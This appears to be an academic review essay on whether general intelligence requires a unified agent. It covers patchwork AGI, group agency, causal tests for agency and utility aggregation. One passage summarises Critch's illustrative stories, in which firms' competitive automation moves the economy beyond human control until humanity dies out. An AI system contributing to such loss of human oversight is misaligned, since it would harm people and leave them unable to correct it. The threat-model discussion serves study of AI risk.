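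Open agencies run a loop that generates candidate answers and then selects among them. Even a poor generator can give the selector a right answer to find if it makes enough tries. If a generator answers a question correctly 1% of the time, the probability that 300 independent tries all fail is $0.99^{300}$, or about 0.05, so the probability of at least one right answer is about 0.95.

Now add a tester that passes 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. On average, the pile contains 3 right answers and 297 wrong ones. The tester passes 2.85 of the right ones and 14.85 of the wrong ones, so only 16% of what passes is right. In terms of odds, the test multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the ratio of the two pass rates:

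$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times\frac{0.95}{0.05}=\frac{19}{99}$$

A second test of the same quality multiplies the odds by 19 again, provided that its mistakes are independent of those of the first.

| Independent tests that an answer must pass | Share of passing answers that are right | Chance that at least one right answer passes, in 300 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 95% |
| One | 16% | 94% |
| Two | 78% | 93% |
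| Three | 99% | 92% |

The generator is equally poor in every row, but a user who picks a passing answer at random will be right 1% of the time with no tests and 99% of the time with three tests. Much of the system's competence therefore comes from selecting answers, and someone who examined only the generator would badly underestimate the system.

The figures in the table depend heavily on the assumption that the tests are independent. Three copies of one language model are likely to share blind spots, and if all three tests pass exactly the same answers, the share of passing answers that are right stays at 16%. Drexler therefore has good reason to ask for diverse critics. There is also a limit to how poor the generator can be, because one that is right one time in a million needs about three million tries for the same 95% chance of at least one right answer.

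It also matters who or what supplies the test. Sometimes the world does, as when someone tries keys in a lock. A program that checks each line of a formal proof can be far simpler than any program that could find the proof. But testing an answer to whether a town should build a bridge requires a broad understanding of what the townspeople need and what might go wrong. The tester would have to be nearly as intelligent as someone who could answer the question directly. Drexler suggests that models could learn to predict human approval from law, news, fiction and other writing, and that rival systems could look for faults in each other's work. He also leaves many judgements to people. To the extent that a system relies on people for its hardest tests, its success is partly due to their general intelligence.

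People may also depend on such loops. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) draws on a theory that creative people generate many ideas without reliably knowing which are good, then keep and develop the few that work. The theory predicts an "equal-odds rule", that each new work has roughly the same chance of being a hit, so people who produce more works have more hits. Kilov also cites a large analysis of scientific careers, which found that a scientist's most influential paper was equally likely to come at any point in their sequence of publications.

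Kilov suggests that some scientists who make repeated breakthroughs may just be lucky, and compares them with ten thousand people who each toss a coin twenty times. About 200 would get fifteen or more heads by chance (Kilov says ten, which understates his case), and an observer who saw only those people might think they had a special technique. However, a rule about the odds within a career doesn't explain why those odds are higher for a trained chemist than for someone without training. The chemist's training has already ruled out most of the bad guesses, even if the guesses she makes are blind compared with perfect foresight.

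### Dividing agency by function

A composed process can also divide up agency itself. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas distinguish four things an agent needs: goals, awareness of its situation, the capacity to plan and the capacity to act. These are closely intertwined in a person, but people often get some of them from other people, as the table shows.

| Arrangement | Goals | Awareness of the situation | Planning | Acting |
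|---|---|---|---|---|
| A client and a coach | Client | Client | Coach | Client |
| A patient who follows a prescribed treatment at home | Patient | Doctor | Doctor | Patient |
| An employer and a website builder | Employer | Employer for the purpose, builder for the details | Mostly employer | Builder |
| An executor carrying out a will | The person who died | Executor | Executor | Executor |

AI systems could take over any of these functions. A map program already plans routes without having goals of its own, and other programs send emails or place orders. Something else has to connect the parts and pass information between them. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas suspect that the difficulty of building these connections may limit what such systems can do.

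Proponents' most important claim is that a system could plan well for someone else's goals without having any of its own. People come close to this when they work out how a burglar would get into their house, since they don't share the burglar's aim. But in practice it may be hard to train a strong general planner without also giving it some aims of its own, which could distort its advice.

The functions also depend on one another, which makes them hard to separate. An engineer who is unsure about the soil will plan to drill a test hole, and the result may change both her plan and her view of what the town should build. If one system holds the information about the situation and another makes the plan, the planning system has to identify what information it needs. Parts that developed together may therefore work better than parts from different suppliers, although nobody has a general estimate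 of how much better.

Dividing the functions doesn't eliminate agency. The client and the coach, like the bridge builders and their adviser, may together be an agent even if the coach, in that role, is not. A component could therefore have general planning ability without being a unified agent itself, if developers can build such a component.

### A patchwork of agents

Drexler mostly describes systems that people design. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind are more concerned about what might emerge without a designer. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), they propose the patchwork AGI hypothesis, which holds that general capability may first appear in a network of AI agents that are not general individually. Agents would send each task to whichever of them had the best skills or tools for it, and would divide up tasks that none could do alone. Shared communication standards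 would let them find and use one another's skills.

Tomašev and colleagues conclude that a group of agents can do financial analysis although none of its members can. In their example, agent A coordinates the work on a financial report. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and agent D runs code to analyse trends. Agent A then combines everything into a summary.

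The example is less convincing than it looks. Agent A has to know what belongs in a financial report, whom to ask for it and whether the answers fit together. It mainly lacks a search tool, a document reader and a way to run code, all of which its developer could add. A better example would be a group whose members could not do the job alone even with one another's tools.

Tomašev and colleagues make a stronger argument, based on cost. The most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Demand then supports many specialised agents and systems that send work to the right one. On this view, AGI would be a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents, and no single system would have it. They expect the timing to depend on how cheaply businesses can connect agents and substitute them for human labour. If these costs stay high, the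 network will remain sparse and general capability will come later.

One of their premises is now out of date. They wrote that individual agents could not yet complete long tasks, and that most models had a time horizon of less than three hours in software engineering. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes half the time. METR, the research organisation that developed this measure, has since put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) it calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Better single agents weaken the case that a network will become general first, because each agent has fewer gaps for the others to fill. The argument from cost still holds, because a model that can do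 every task may be too expensive to use for all of them.

Standard tests designed for a single model can't be given to a network, so Tomašev and colleagues propose other signs that general capability has emerged. The main one is that a network routinely solves problems, across enough different fields, that none of its members can solve alone. Observers could also track how complex the best groups' tasks become and how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability. Another sign would be stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information, which they call "intelligence cores". They accept that general capability may emerge gradually, with no clear moment of arrival, although a much better coordinating program could also bring it about suddenly.

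These signs would show that a network was capable, but not that it was something other than an agent. A stable cluster in constant communication might have much of the unity that the hypothesis seems not to require. Tomašev and colleagues say that AI agents could form group agents, as people do in corporations, with beliefs and motives different from those of their members. They would also count a network that included people as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow tasks. A network that depended on people for its hardest judgements would be much weaker evidence that limited parts are enough.

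### Societies and islands

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that human intelligence was never really a property of individuals, and that each great increase in intelligence came from a new form of social organisation. Among primates, intelligence grew with the size of the group. Language let people build on knowledge that others had discovered, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any member could. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy. In their view, the accounting system was in practice more intelligent than he was.

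An institution can outperform its members at its own task without being more general than they are. The system certainly did something the scribe could not, but it did only one thing. It could not have learned to set a broken leg, whereas the scribe perhaps could have.

Evans and colleagues also find something like social interaction inside single AI models. Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. In experiments with two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, the intermediate text contained what looked like debates between different perspectives, with questions and corrections. To test whether this mattered, the experimenters prompted and strengthened the conversational style, and they report that this style accounts for the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. In other work, training that rewarded only correct answers also increased this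 behaviour.

If this holds up, it is good evidence that disagreement helps reasoning, but weaker evidence for composed processes, because every voice in the debate comes from the same model, with the same learned knowledge, and has access to everything the others have written. A unified agent could also argue with itself, as the engineer did when she crossed out her own sketches.

Kilov goes further than Evans and colleagues in thinking that general intelligence might not need much communication between its parts. He is replying to David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who hold that true intelligence does "more with less". Their example is the inverse square law, one mathematical form that describes gravity, light and electric force. They contrast such insight with "vast assemblages of diverse calculators", which gain abilities only by adding more parts. Kilov answers that most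 human expertise resembles these assemblages.

Kilov cites a lot of evidence that expertise is narrow. Neurologists do badly at diagnosing heart disease, and radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Chess masters remember real positions far better than beginners do, but most of that advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. Expert accountants had more trouble than novices in applying a new tax law that replaced one they knew. Kilov concludes that experts seem flexible mainly because they have seen so many cases before. He argues that if we call such people intelligent, we should say the same of an "archipelago of experts", a system of millions of specialised modules with few connections and no unifying principles.

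One of his own examples suggests the opposite. Psychologists had people read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. They then asked them how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays that would also damage healthy tissue at full strength. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In one experiment, only 3 of 15 people found it without being told that the story was relevant. When people were told to use the story, all of them solved the problem in one experiment, and 76% found a full or partial solution in another. So people rarely noticed the analogy by themselves, but most could use it once it was pointed out. The hint could not have helped if military stories and medical problems were handled by separate modules with no connection between them.

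The evidence about experts also covers only the skills they already have. A neurologist who is poor at cardiology can retrain as a cardiologist, and she can also learn to sail. Kilov accepts that people can carry abstract ideas into new fields, but says they usually do so by acquiring more knowledge specific to each field. He may be right, but the ability to acquire that knowledge still has to be explained. An archipelago with a fixed set of skills could be impressively competent and still lack that ability. To learn as the neurologist does, it would need something like Drexler's development services, which could detect a missing skill and build it.

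## The view that agency can exist at several levels at once

Some philosophers and AI researchers think a system can be both one agent and many parts, though people who argue about unified agents and composed processes often treat these as competing descriptions. For example, a shipping company may be trying to take over a rival while one of its managers is trying to get promoted, and the manager may be torn between finishing a report and going home. On this view, there are agents at more than one level, and there is no need to decide which of them is the real one.

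### Predicting by goals

This view usually starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of predicting what something will do, which he called stances. An engineer using the physical stance could in principle predict a chess computer's next move from the currents in its circuits. A programmer using the design stance could predict it from how the program works. An opponent using the intentional stance assumes that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a good move. This is the only practical stance during a game.

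Dennett held that to have beliefs and desires is just to be a system that the intentional stance reliably predicts. The test is whether this stance predicts the system better than other stances do. Physics already predicts where a rock rolling downhill will go, so saying that it wants to reach the valley does not improve the prediction. A thermostat is a harder case because we can predict it by saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder, but a one-line description of the switch works just as well.

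"Better" must mean more than "more accurate", because a being with unlimited computing power could predict people from physics alone. Dennett replied that such a being would still miss patterns in what people do. It might predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as she typed an order without seeing that a phone call would have had the same effect on the market. Only someone who describes her as wanting to buy shares can see that.

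This criterion does not mention size, bodies or unity. The stockbroker can meet it, and so can the bank that employs her.

### Groups with attitudes of their own

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that companies, churches and states can be agents over and above their members. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) gives their three conditions for agency, each necessary and together sufficient. An agent must have states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both and act on them.

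Pettit illustrates the conditions with a simple robot that sets fallen bottles upright. It scans a table top for a bottle on its side and adjusts its movements to the bottle's size, distance and direction. The town that builds its bridge through a chain of offices arguably meets the same conditions. Its files record that the eastern bank is soft, its adopted plan sets the aim, and its contractors act on both. The shoppers in a crowded mall do not meet them, because "the crowd wants to get out of the rain" only sums up what each shopper wants.

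A group's attitudes can also differ from those of every member. The group needs consistent judgements to act sensibly, but a majority can accept each of several premises even though every member rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the group stands by the premises, it must accept a conclusion that none of its members believes. An observer who counted only the members' opinions on the conclusion would predict the wrong decision.

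List and Pettit do not think this requires a mysterious group mind. On his project page *Group agency and social ontology*, List says that good social science often has to attribute attitudes to groups, but that group agency has "individualistic" foundations. The members' attitudes and the way the group combines them are enough to produce the group's attitudes.

One objection is that group members behave strategically. A councillor who opposes a bridge might vote that the ground is unsafe even though she thinks it is fine. An observer then can't predict the council's judgement about the ground without knowing what she wants, so treating the council as a single reasoner may be misleading. This is a good reason to check whether the group-level description works for a particular council, but a weaker reason to reject group agents altogether, since individual people also adjust their premises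 to reach conclusions they like.

As with the town's chain of offices, the members are already generally intelligent, so the theory gives only limited support to composed processes.

### Agents that consist of agents

In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), presented as a conversation with Anthropic's language model Claude, Jan Kulveit wants a theory that covers all levels of agency together. He is interested in systems where at least two levels are worth modelling as agents, with a "superagent" made up of "subagents". He uses Dennett's stances as a working test, but admits he has no satisfactory account of what separates a real superagent from agents that merely happen to be together.

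The parts and the whole influence each other in these systems. Employees shape what a company aims at, and the company may in turn try to make its employees more loyal because loyalty serves its other aims. Kulveit also wants to describe conflicts between levels and cases in which the whole gains agency at its members' expense. For example, six friends who walk together on Sundays might form a club whose committee comes to choose every route and fine anyone who stays at home. The club could then plan a year ahead, but its members would have less say over how they spend their Sundays.

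Kulveit thinks the mathematics for describing agency at several levels is missing. In a standard model of voting, the voters are agents but the result is a decision, which cannot hold beliefs or vote in a larger election. He wants mathematics that uses the same type of object at every level. He sees some promise in active inference, a theory from neuroscience that describes both perception and action in terms of beliefs and predictions. He compares the subject today to the study of conflict and cooperation before game theory, when people had many scattered insights but no common formal language. His post is a proposal for such a theory.

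Kulveit also applies the idea within a single person. Some people seem to run an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motives, while he tries to get his own desires to cooperate. This is more compatible than it may seem with Korsgaard's picture of the woman who must choose between her train and her sick friend. Korsgaard explains why the woman has to reach one decision, and Kulveit asks what happens afterwards to the parts of her that wanted something else.

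A reader's comment on the post suggests a toy test for when several agents act as one. A group has a joint intention if some set of preferences would make its joint choice the single best option. Suppose that two players can each choose heads, tails or the flip of a fair coin. If both choose heads, a joint preference for two heads would explain their choice. If both flip, the four possible results are equally likely, and no joint preference makes this the single best option, because choosing the best of the four results directly would be at least as good. Each player could still have her own reason to flip, such as a fear that the other will anticipate any definite choice, in which case there would be two agents but no group agent.

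The test is much too easy to pass, and the commenter partly concedes this by calling it extremely simplistic. Two strangers in different cities who both happened to choose heads would count as having a joint intention.

### A test by experiment

A better test comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which proposes that agents are systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

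Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. Ice on the floor sometimes makes it slip the opposite way. Let $p$ be the chance that the mouse ends up where it meant to go, and $q$ the chance that there is cheese on the right. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

| Situation | Chance of cheese if it heads right | Chance if it heads left |
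|---|---|---|
| Some ice, cheese usually on the right ($p = 0.75$, $q = 0.9$) | 70% | 30% |
| Some ice, cheese usually on the left ($p = 0.75$, $q = 0.1$) | 30% | 70% |
| So much ice that it usually slips ($p = 0.25$, $q = 0.9$) | 30% | 70% |

An experimenter changes the cheese or the ice, gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change, and sees whether it starts heading left. If it does, it was going right because of the result it expected. A further experiment separates goals from means by making the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese. The mouse should then stop responding to changes in the ice, which would show that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

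A firm passes this test if it would change its price after learning that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A thermostat fails because, if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, it would still switch the heater on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent.

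A river fails in much the same way as the rock. Suppose water turns left at a fork because the ground is lower on that side, and the left branch leads to the sea. If engineers reroute the left branch into a desert basin many miles away, the water at the fork will still turn left. A dam could raise the water level at the fork and send the water right, but the water would then be responding to that level, not to where either branch leads.

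The thermostat example also applies to many AI systems. Kenton and colleagues say that a program that has learned by trial and error will generally not be an agent once its developers freeze it, although the training process that produced it was one. Some frozen systems may be exceptions, because they no longer learn in the usual sense but can still adapt to what they read. If a user tells a language model that the "delete" button now saves files, the model may press a different button, even though none of its learned numbers have changed.

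The test can also find agents at two levels. In one common machine learning design, a program called the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another called the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. A detailed model contains two agents. The critic is trying to predict accurately, and the actor is trying to follow the critic's advice, so neither is trying to get reward for its own sake. A coarser model contains a single agent that is trying to get reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate. They also describe a mistaken model that treats only the critic as an agent, which would lead an analyst to conclude wrongly that the system was not trying to affect its reward.

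This is the clearest formal support for the view that agency can exist at several levels. Its main limitation is that it can treat a team as a single agent. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method identifies agents correctly under several assumptions, one of which rules out separate agents with the same goal. When they apply it to a person and a robot who share a goal, the method attributes all the pair's decisions to one agent, which they count as an error and hope to correct. Someone who believes in group agents might accept that the pair is an agent, but would still want the method to identify the person and the robot as agents too.

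*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) proposes a similar definition, which it calls functional agency. A system must generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and maintain or improve its performance by adapting when that relationship changes. The requirement to represent outcomes makes this definition somewhat stricter than a test of behaviour alone.

### Whether the answer depends on the frame

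The actor and critic are two agents in one model and a single agent in another. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system is an agent always depends on the observer's reference frame. They define an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer has to make a separate choice before applying each of these conditions, and that the four choices make up the reference frame.

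An agent's boundary can depend on what the agent is doing. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person wielding a stick. The stick may be part of the agent that acts and observes, or just another object in her surroundings.

*Source of action.* A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. Tracing causes, however, requires choosing which variables to include, as Kenton and colleagues concede about their own method. If their model of the mouse left out the cheese, the mouse would appear to want to be in a particular position.

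Any behaviour is consistent with some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Mathematically, if every outcome has a value of zero, every action is equally good, so any behaviour fits that goal. Ruling out such goals requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

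A chess program can follow a fixed rule that assigns one move to each position. An observer can say that the program adapts, because its move changes with the position, or that it never adapts, because its rule stays the same.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. They argue well that the observer has to choose a frame, but less convincingly that the choice is arbitrary. A frame in which rocks have goals is poor because it predicts nothing about rocks that physics does not. They suggest that Dennett's idea of usefulness could become a rule for selecting frames, but they do not settle on a rule.

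If they are right, the question of whether the town's chain of offices is an agent has no answer until someone specifies where the chain ends and what counts as its goal. But once two people agree on a frame, they cannot both be right if they give different answers. Many of the questions people care about also have the same answer in every frame. Observers on a train and on the platform measure different speeds for a passenger, but they agree on whether two trains collide. Similarly, people can find out whether the chain could build a hospital next, or whether it would obstruct a vote to cancel the bridge, without deciding whether it is an agent.

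Frame-dependence therefore has little effect on the dispute over abilities and costs. It is a bigger problem for the claim that general intelligence *requires* an agent, because someone could make that claim true or false just by redrawing a boundary. Defenders of the claim would have to name the properties they think are necessary, such as a shared store of knowledge or a lasting goal. Abel and colleagues treat the relationship between intelligence and agency as an open question.

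### Processes that outlast their participants

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) describes processes that tend to continue no matter who carries out which steps, rather than calling everything an agent. His simplest example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the rest keep going and she catches up. The person in front may change several times along the way. Persuading the whole group to go somewhere else can even be easier than persuading one member to leave it.

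Critch's main concern is competition between companies that use AI. In one story, companies automate their managers first, and in another, their engineers. In each version, companies that automate less lose ground, so the economy moves away from human control and humanity eventually dies out. Critch offers the stories as illustrations, not as evidence that this will happen. They show how someone could predict the general direction of events without knowing who would do what. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the concept, says in a comment that roles such as producer and consumer explain these processes better than the particular agents who fill them.

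Critch thinks calling the processes agents would confuse more than it would help. He compares agent-based and process-based descriptions to chemistry and biology, which both describe the human body without contradicting each other. Someone who focuses on agents may try to give each AI system better aims, while someone who focuses on the process may try to reduce the competitive pressure. Critch thinks both approaches are valuable and probably necessary.

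In his first example, the group of walkers passes the causal test, because they will choose another restaurant if they learn that theirs has closed. The race to automate may fail it, since each company may respond only to its own profits, with nothing responding to where the race is taking them all. Yet both processes return to their course after a disturbance, which is all that Soares required for a system to "want" something. A process can therefore be very persistent even if neither it nor anyone else chose where it is heading.

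### Agents as products

The accounts so far concern how existing agents combine. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) ask how agents form in the first place. They criticise a widely used definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, because it assumes that the agent already has a boundary and a goal, and so leaves out the process that produced them. They argue that general intelligence begins with forming problems, before an agent exists to solve them.

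They call the formation of a distinct thing "individuation", a term from the philosopher Gilbert Simondon. For example, two people with different views who have to act together may argue until they agree on some points. Their agreement shapes what they do next, and the pair acquires an identity that neither person brought to the argument. Their remaining disagreements may later change the pair or break it up.

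Weinbaum and Veitas also sketch how this could happen without any people. In a network of interacting elements, some will happen to form clusters whose members affect one another more than they affect the rest. If interacting makes them more likely to interact again, these clusters become more distinct. Some develop loops in which each part helps to keep others going, and such a cluster can maintain itself as an individual. It can then become an element in a larger network, where the process repeats. Most individuals keep changing their parts, so Weinbaum and Veitas speak of "fluid identities".

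Their leading example is evolution, which they think deserves to be called general intelligence more than anything else. Evolution had no goal and no agent in charge, yet it produced organisms with excellent solutions to problems that nobody had stated. This is a strong reason to think that a process without a unified agent can *produce* general intelligence. But evolution led to written contracts and proven theorems only by producing human beings, who are the standard example of unified agents. It is therefore poor evidence that a process can achieve such things without producing unified agents.

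### Whether agents everywhere would predict anything

Gardner and Baulin complained that some definitions count thermostats and soap bubbles as agents. The same complaint applies to the view that cells, people, companies and countries are all agents. If every outcome can be described as some agent getting what it wanted, the description doesn't rule any of them out.

This objection applies most strongly to Weinbaum and Veitas. They attribute a limited form of intelligence even to rivers and galaxies, and say their concept "can never be spoken of clearly". They argue that any precise definition would assume the boundaries and goals whose origin they want to explain. That may justify the attempt, but readers still can't tell what observation would count against the concept. Their sketch of clusters is more useful because researchers could simulate it and see whether lasting boundaries form.

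The other accounts have better replies. Dennett's criterion excludes the rolling rock because attributing goals to it does not improve on physics. Kulveit uses the same criterion to distinguish a corporation from a random crowd, and List and Pettit's conditions exclude mere collections of people. Kenton and colleagues propose an experimental test that a system can fail. Critch bases predictions on the forces that keep a process on course, without claiming that the process has beliefs or desires. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a theory of agency in living things, also tries to make claims about agency falsifiable and to state the scale at which they apply. It reserves "agency" for systems that adjust how they interact with their surroundings in anticipation, and treats self-maintenance alone as a separate condition.

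These replies work only if people make the comparisons. For example, a researcher could forecast in two ways how a company will respond to a new tax, using the company's stated aims and past decisions for one forecast and its managers' interests for the other. Once most of the managers had left, she could repeat the comparison with the next tax. If the company-level forecast still worked, while the other had to be redone for each new manager, she would have good evidence of an agent at the level of the company. If the company-level forecast failed as soon as the old managers left, the aims had probably been theirs.

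## When a group of reasoners counts as one agent

If a company's aims predict its decisions better than its managers' interests do, that is evidence that the company is itself an agent. Decision theorists have a stricter standard, that all of a system's choices should fit a single scale of value. They call a system that meets it an expected-utility maximiser. Many writers on advanced AI have assumed that any sufficiently competent system would be one, because otherwise it would waste its resources. If they are right, a composed process could become highly competent only by behaving as a single agent would.

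### The axioms and the money pump

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard its usual form in the 1940s. They considered an agent that chooses between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. They stated conditions on its preferences that textbooks now usually present as four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
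- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% is the same in both cases. The same holds for any other percentage above zero.

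They proved that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when someone could give every outcome $x$ a number $u(x)$, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average:

$$EU(L) = \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that lottery $L$ leads to outcome $x_i$. The utility scale is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Doubling all of an agent's utilities, or adding ten to each, would not change any of its choices.

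The money pump is the usual argument that a competent system would obey the axioms. Suppose three councillors choose a bridge design by majority vote.

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Arch | Beam | Suspension |
| Ben | Beam | Suspension | Arch |
| Carla | Suspension | Arch | Beam |

Although each councillor's ranking is consistent, the council's majority preferences form a cycle. One majority prefers the arch to the beam, another prefers the beam to the suspension bridge, and a third prefers the suspension bridge to the arch. Suppose the council owns plans for an arch. A consultant offers to replace them with plans for a suspension bridge for €10,000, and Ben and Carla vote in favour. He then offers plans for a beam bridge for another €10,000, which Ana and Ben accept. Finally, Ana and Carla vote to pay €10,000 for plans for an arch.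 The town has spent €30,000 to get back the plans it started with, and the consultant can repeat the same three offers.

This money pump works only against a council that has intransitive preferences and doesn't see what is happening. A real council would probably notice by the third offer and refuse to reopen the question. The threat of losing money is a good reason to have a rule like this, but the rule need not give the council a utility function.

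### How little the axioms demand

Drexler accepts the theorem but thinks it implies very little about AI services. A system satisfies the axioms if it never acts, if it values all outcomes equally, or if it acts only once, because inconsistency requires at least two choices. His translation program can't violate them, however much knowledge it contains, because it always translates the same sentence the same way. Drexler also imagines a car that drives wherever its passenger asks and uses a vast model of human approval to decide how to steer. The car could be extremely intelligent even though its task ends when it reaches the passenger's destination.

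In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that the theorem by itself rules nothing out, because any behaviour fits some goal. For example, suppose a robot only twitches. It perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns one to the complete history of the world in which it makes exactly those twitches, and zero to every other history. Similarly, the council could be said to have valued going through all three designs and paid €30,000 to do so.

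So the claim that competent systems maximise expected utility predicts nothing until someone says what the utility can depend on. If it can depend only on the finished bridge and the town's money, the council fails the test. That restriction comes from what we know about councils, not from the theorem. Someone who worries about powerful AI could instead restrict the utility to money, energy and computing power, which are useful for almost everything. But Soares and Christiano disagree about whether training makes a system care about such things, and the question remains open.

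Drexler also replies that there is no canonical way to add up the utilities of several agents, and that rational agents can end up with a result that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. Suppose two contractors on the bridge each have a survey of the soil. Sharing a survey costs its owner €1,000 and saves the other contractor €3,000. Each does better by keeping his own survey whatever the other does, so neither shares, and each misses a net gain of €2,000. A single firm that owned both surveys would have used them together.

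He also points out that a client can address the members of a group separately. A client who distrusts a plan can show it to the planner's competitor, and treating the two as one agent hides that option. This is a real difference, but people can also address a company's departments separately, and the company may still be an agent. Asking the competitor helps only if its answer doesn't depend on a deal with the planner.

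These replies show that a group of rational agents need not be a single maximiser. They don't show that it won't become one, since the two contractors would gain €4,000 between them by signing a contract.

### Three judges and one verdict

An expected-utility maximiser also needs consistent beliefs, which can be hard for a group to maintain. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described a court that must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

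| | Was there a contract? | Was there a breach? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge reasons correctly, but the majority's answers on the contract, the breach and liability contradict one another. The defendant loses if the court votes on the contract and the breach and then applies the law, but wins if it votes only on liability. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox.

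List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, note that a group's majority votes can also conflict over time. A political party might promise lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, each by majority vote. Because a different majority can carry each vote, the party could then reject cuts to other spending in September, leaving it with a budget that doesn't add up. A unified agent's commitments have to fit together over months as well as on a single day.

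They proved that changing the voting rule does not solve the problem. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, the claim that both are true and the denial of that claim. It says that no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of views, provided that each member's views are complete, consistent and include whatever follows from them.
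- It treats all members equally.
- It treats all propositions equally, so that two propositions accepted by the same people get the same verdict.
- The group's resulting views are also complete, consistent and include whatever follows from them.

The judges' case shows why. Equal treatment of members and propositions means that the court's verdict on a claim can depend only on how many judges accept it. Two judges accept that there was a contract, two accept that there was a breach, and two accept that there were not both. The court must therefore accept all three claims or reject all three, however it counts the votes. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it also contradicts itself, because completeness requires it to accept that there were both a contract and a breach, although it has rejected each.

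A group that wants to be consistent therefore has to give something up. List and Pettit discuss four workable ways to do this, and the court could apply them as follows.

| What the court gives up | How it then decides | The price |
|---|---|---|
| Handling every combination of views | The judges talk until they can be lined up so that, on each question, those who say yes are all on one side | Discussion may not bring their views into line |
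| Equal treatment of judges | The presiding judge decides | The other judges' views don't count |
| Equal treatment of propositions | The court votes on contract and breach, then infers liability | It may overrule a majority on liability, and it must agree on which questions come first |
| Having a view on everything | It accepts only claims with more than two-thirds support | In this case, it reaches no view at all |

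A group can reason inconsistently even when each of its members is consistent. It can reason as consistently as one person if it has rules that sometimes override its members. The need for such rules limits parliaments and courts more than AI systems, because a program's components do not need an equal say, so a designer can let one component settle conflicts.

The theorem also applies only to yes-or-no judgements, and List and Pettit deliberately leave degrees of confidence aside. Suppose that each judge is certain of his views and the court averages their probabilities. It will then assign a probability of 67% to a contract, 67% to a breach, and 33% to both, which is consistent. The difficulty returns only when the court has to turn these probabilities into separate yes-or-no findings. AI systems that pooled probabilities could avoid the paradox in the same way. But the result would generally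 depend on whether the members updated on new evidence before or after averaging.

### Adding up what the members want

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 what a group's goals must look like if the group is a maximiser. Suppose that the members and the group all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and agree on the probabilities. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. Then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, apart from a constant that makes no difference to its choices:

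$$U(x) = w_1u_1(x) + w_2u_2(x) + \dots + w_nu_n(x)$$

If the group also sides with any member whose preference nobody else opposes, the weights can all be positive.

Harsanyi's theorem does not guarantee that a group will satisfy the axioms, and it does not determine the weights. Drexler's objection to adding up utilities therefore still applies. Each member's utility scale is arbitrary, so equal weights have no clear meaning until someone decides how to compare one member's units with another's.

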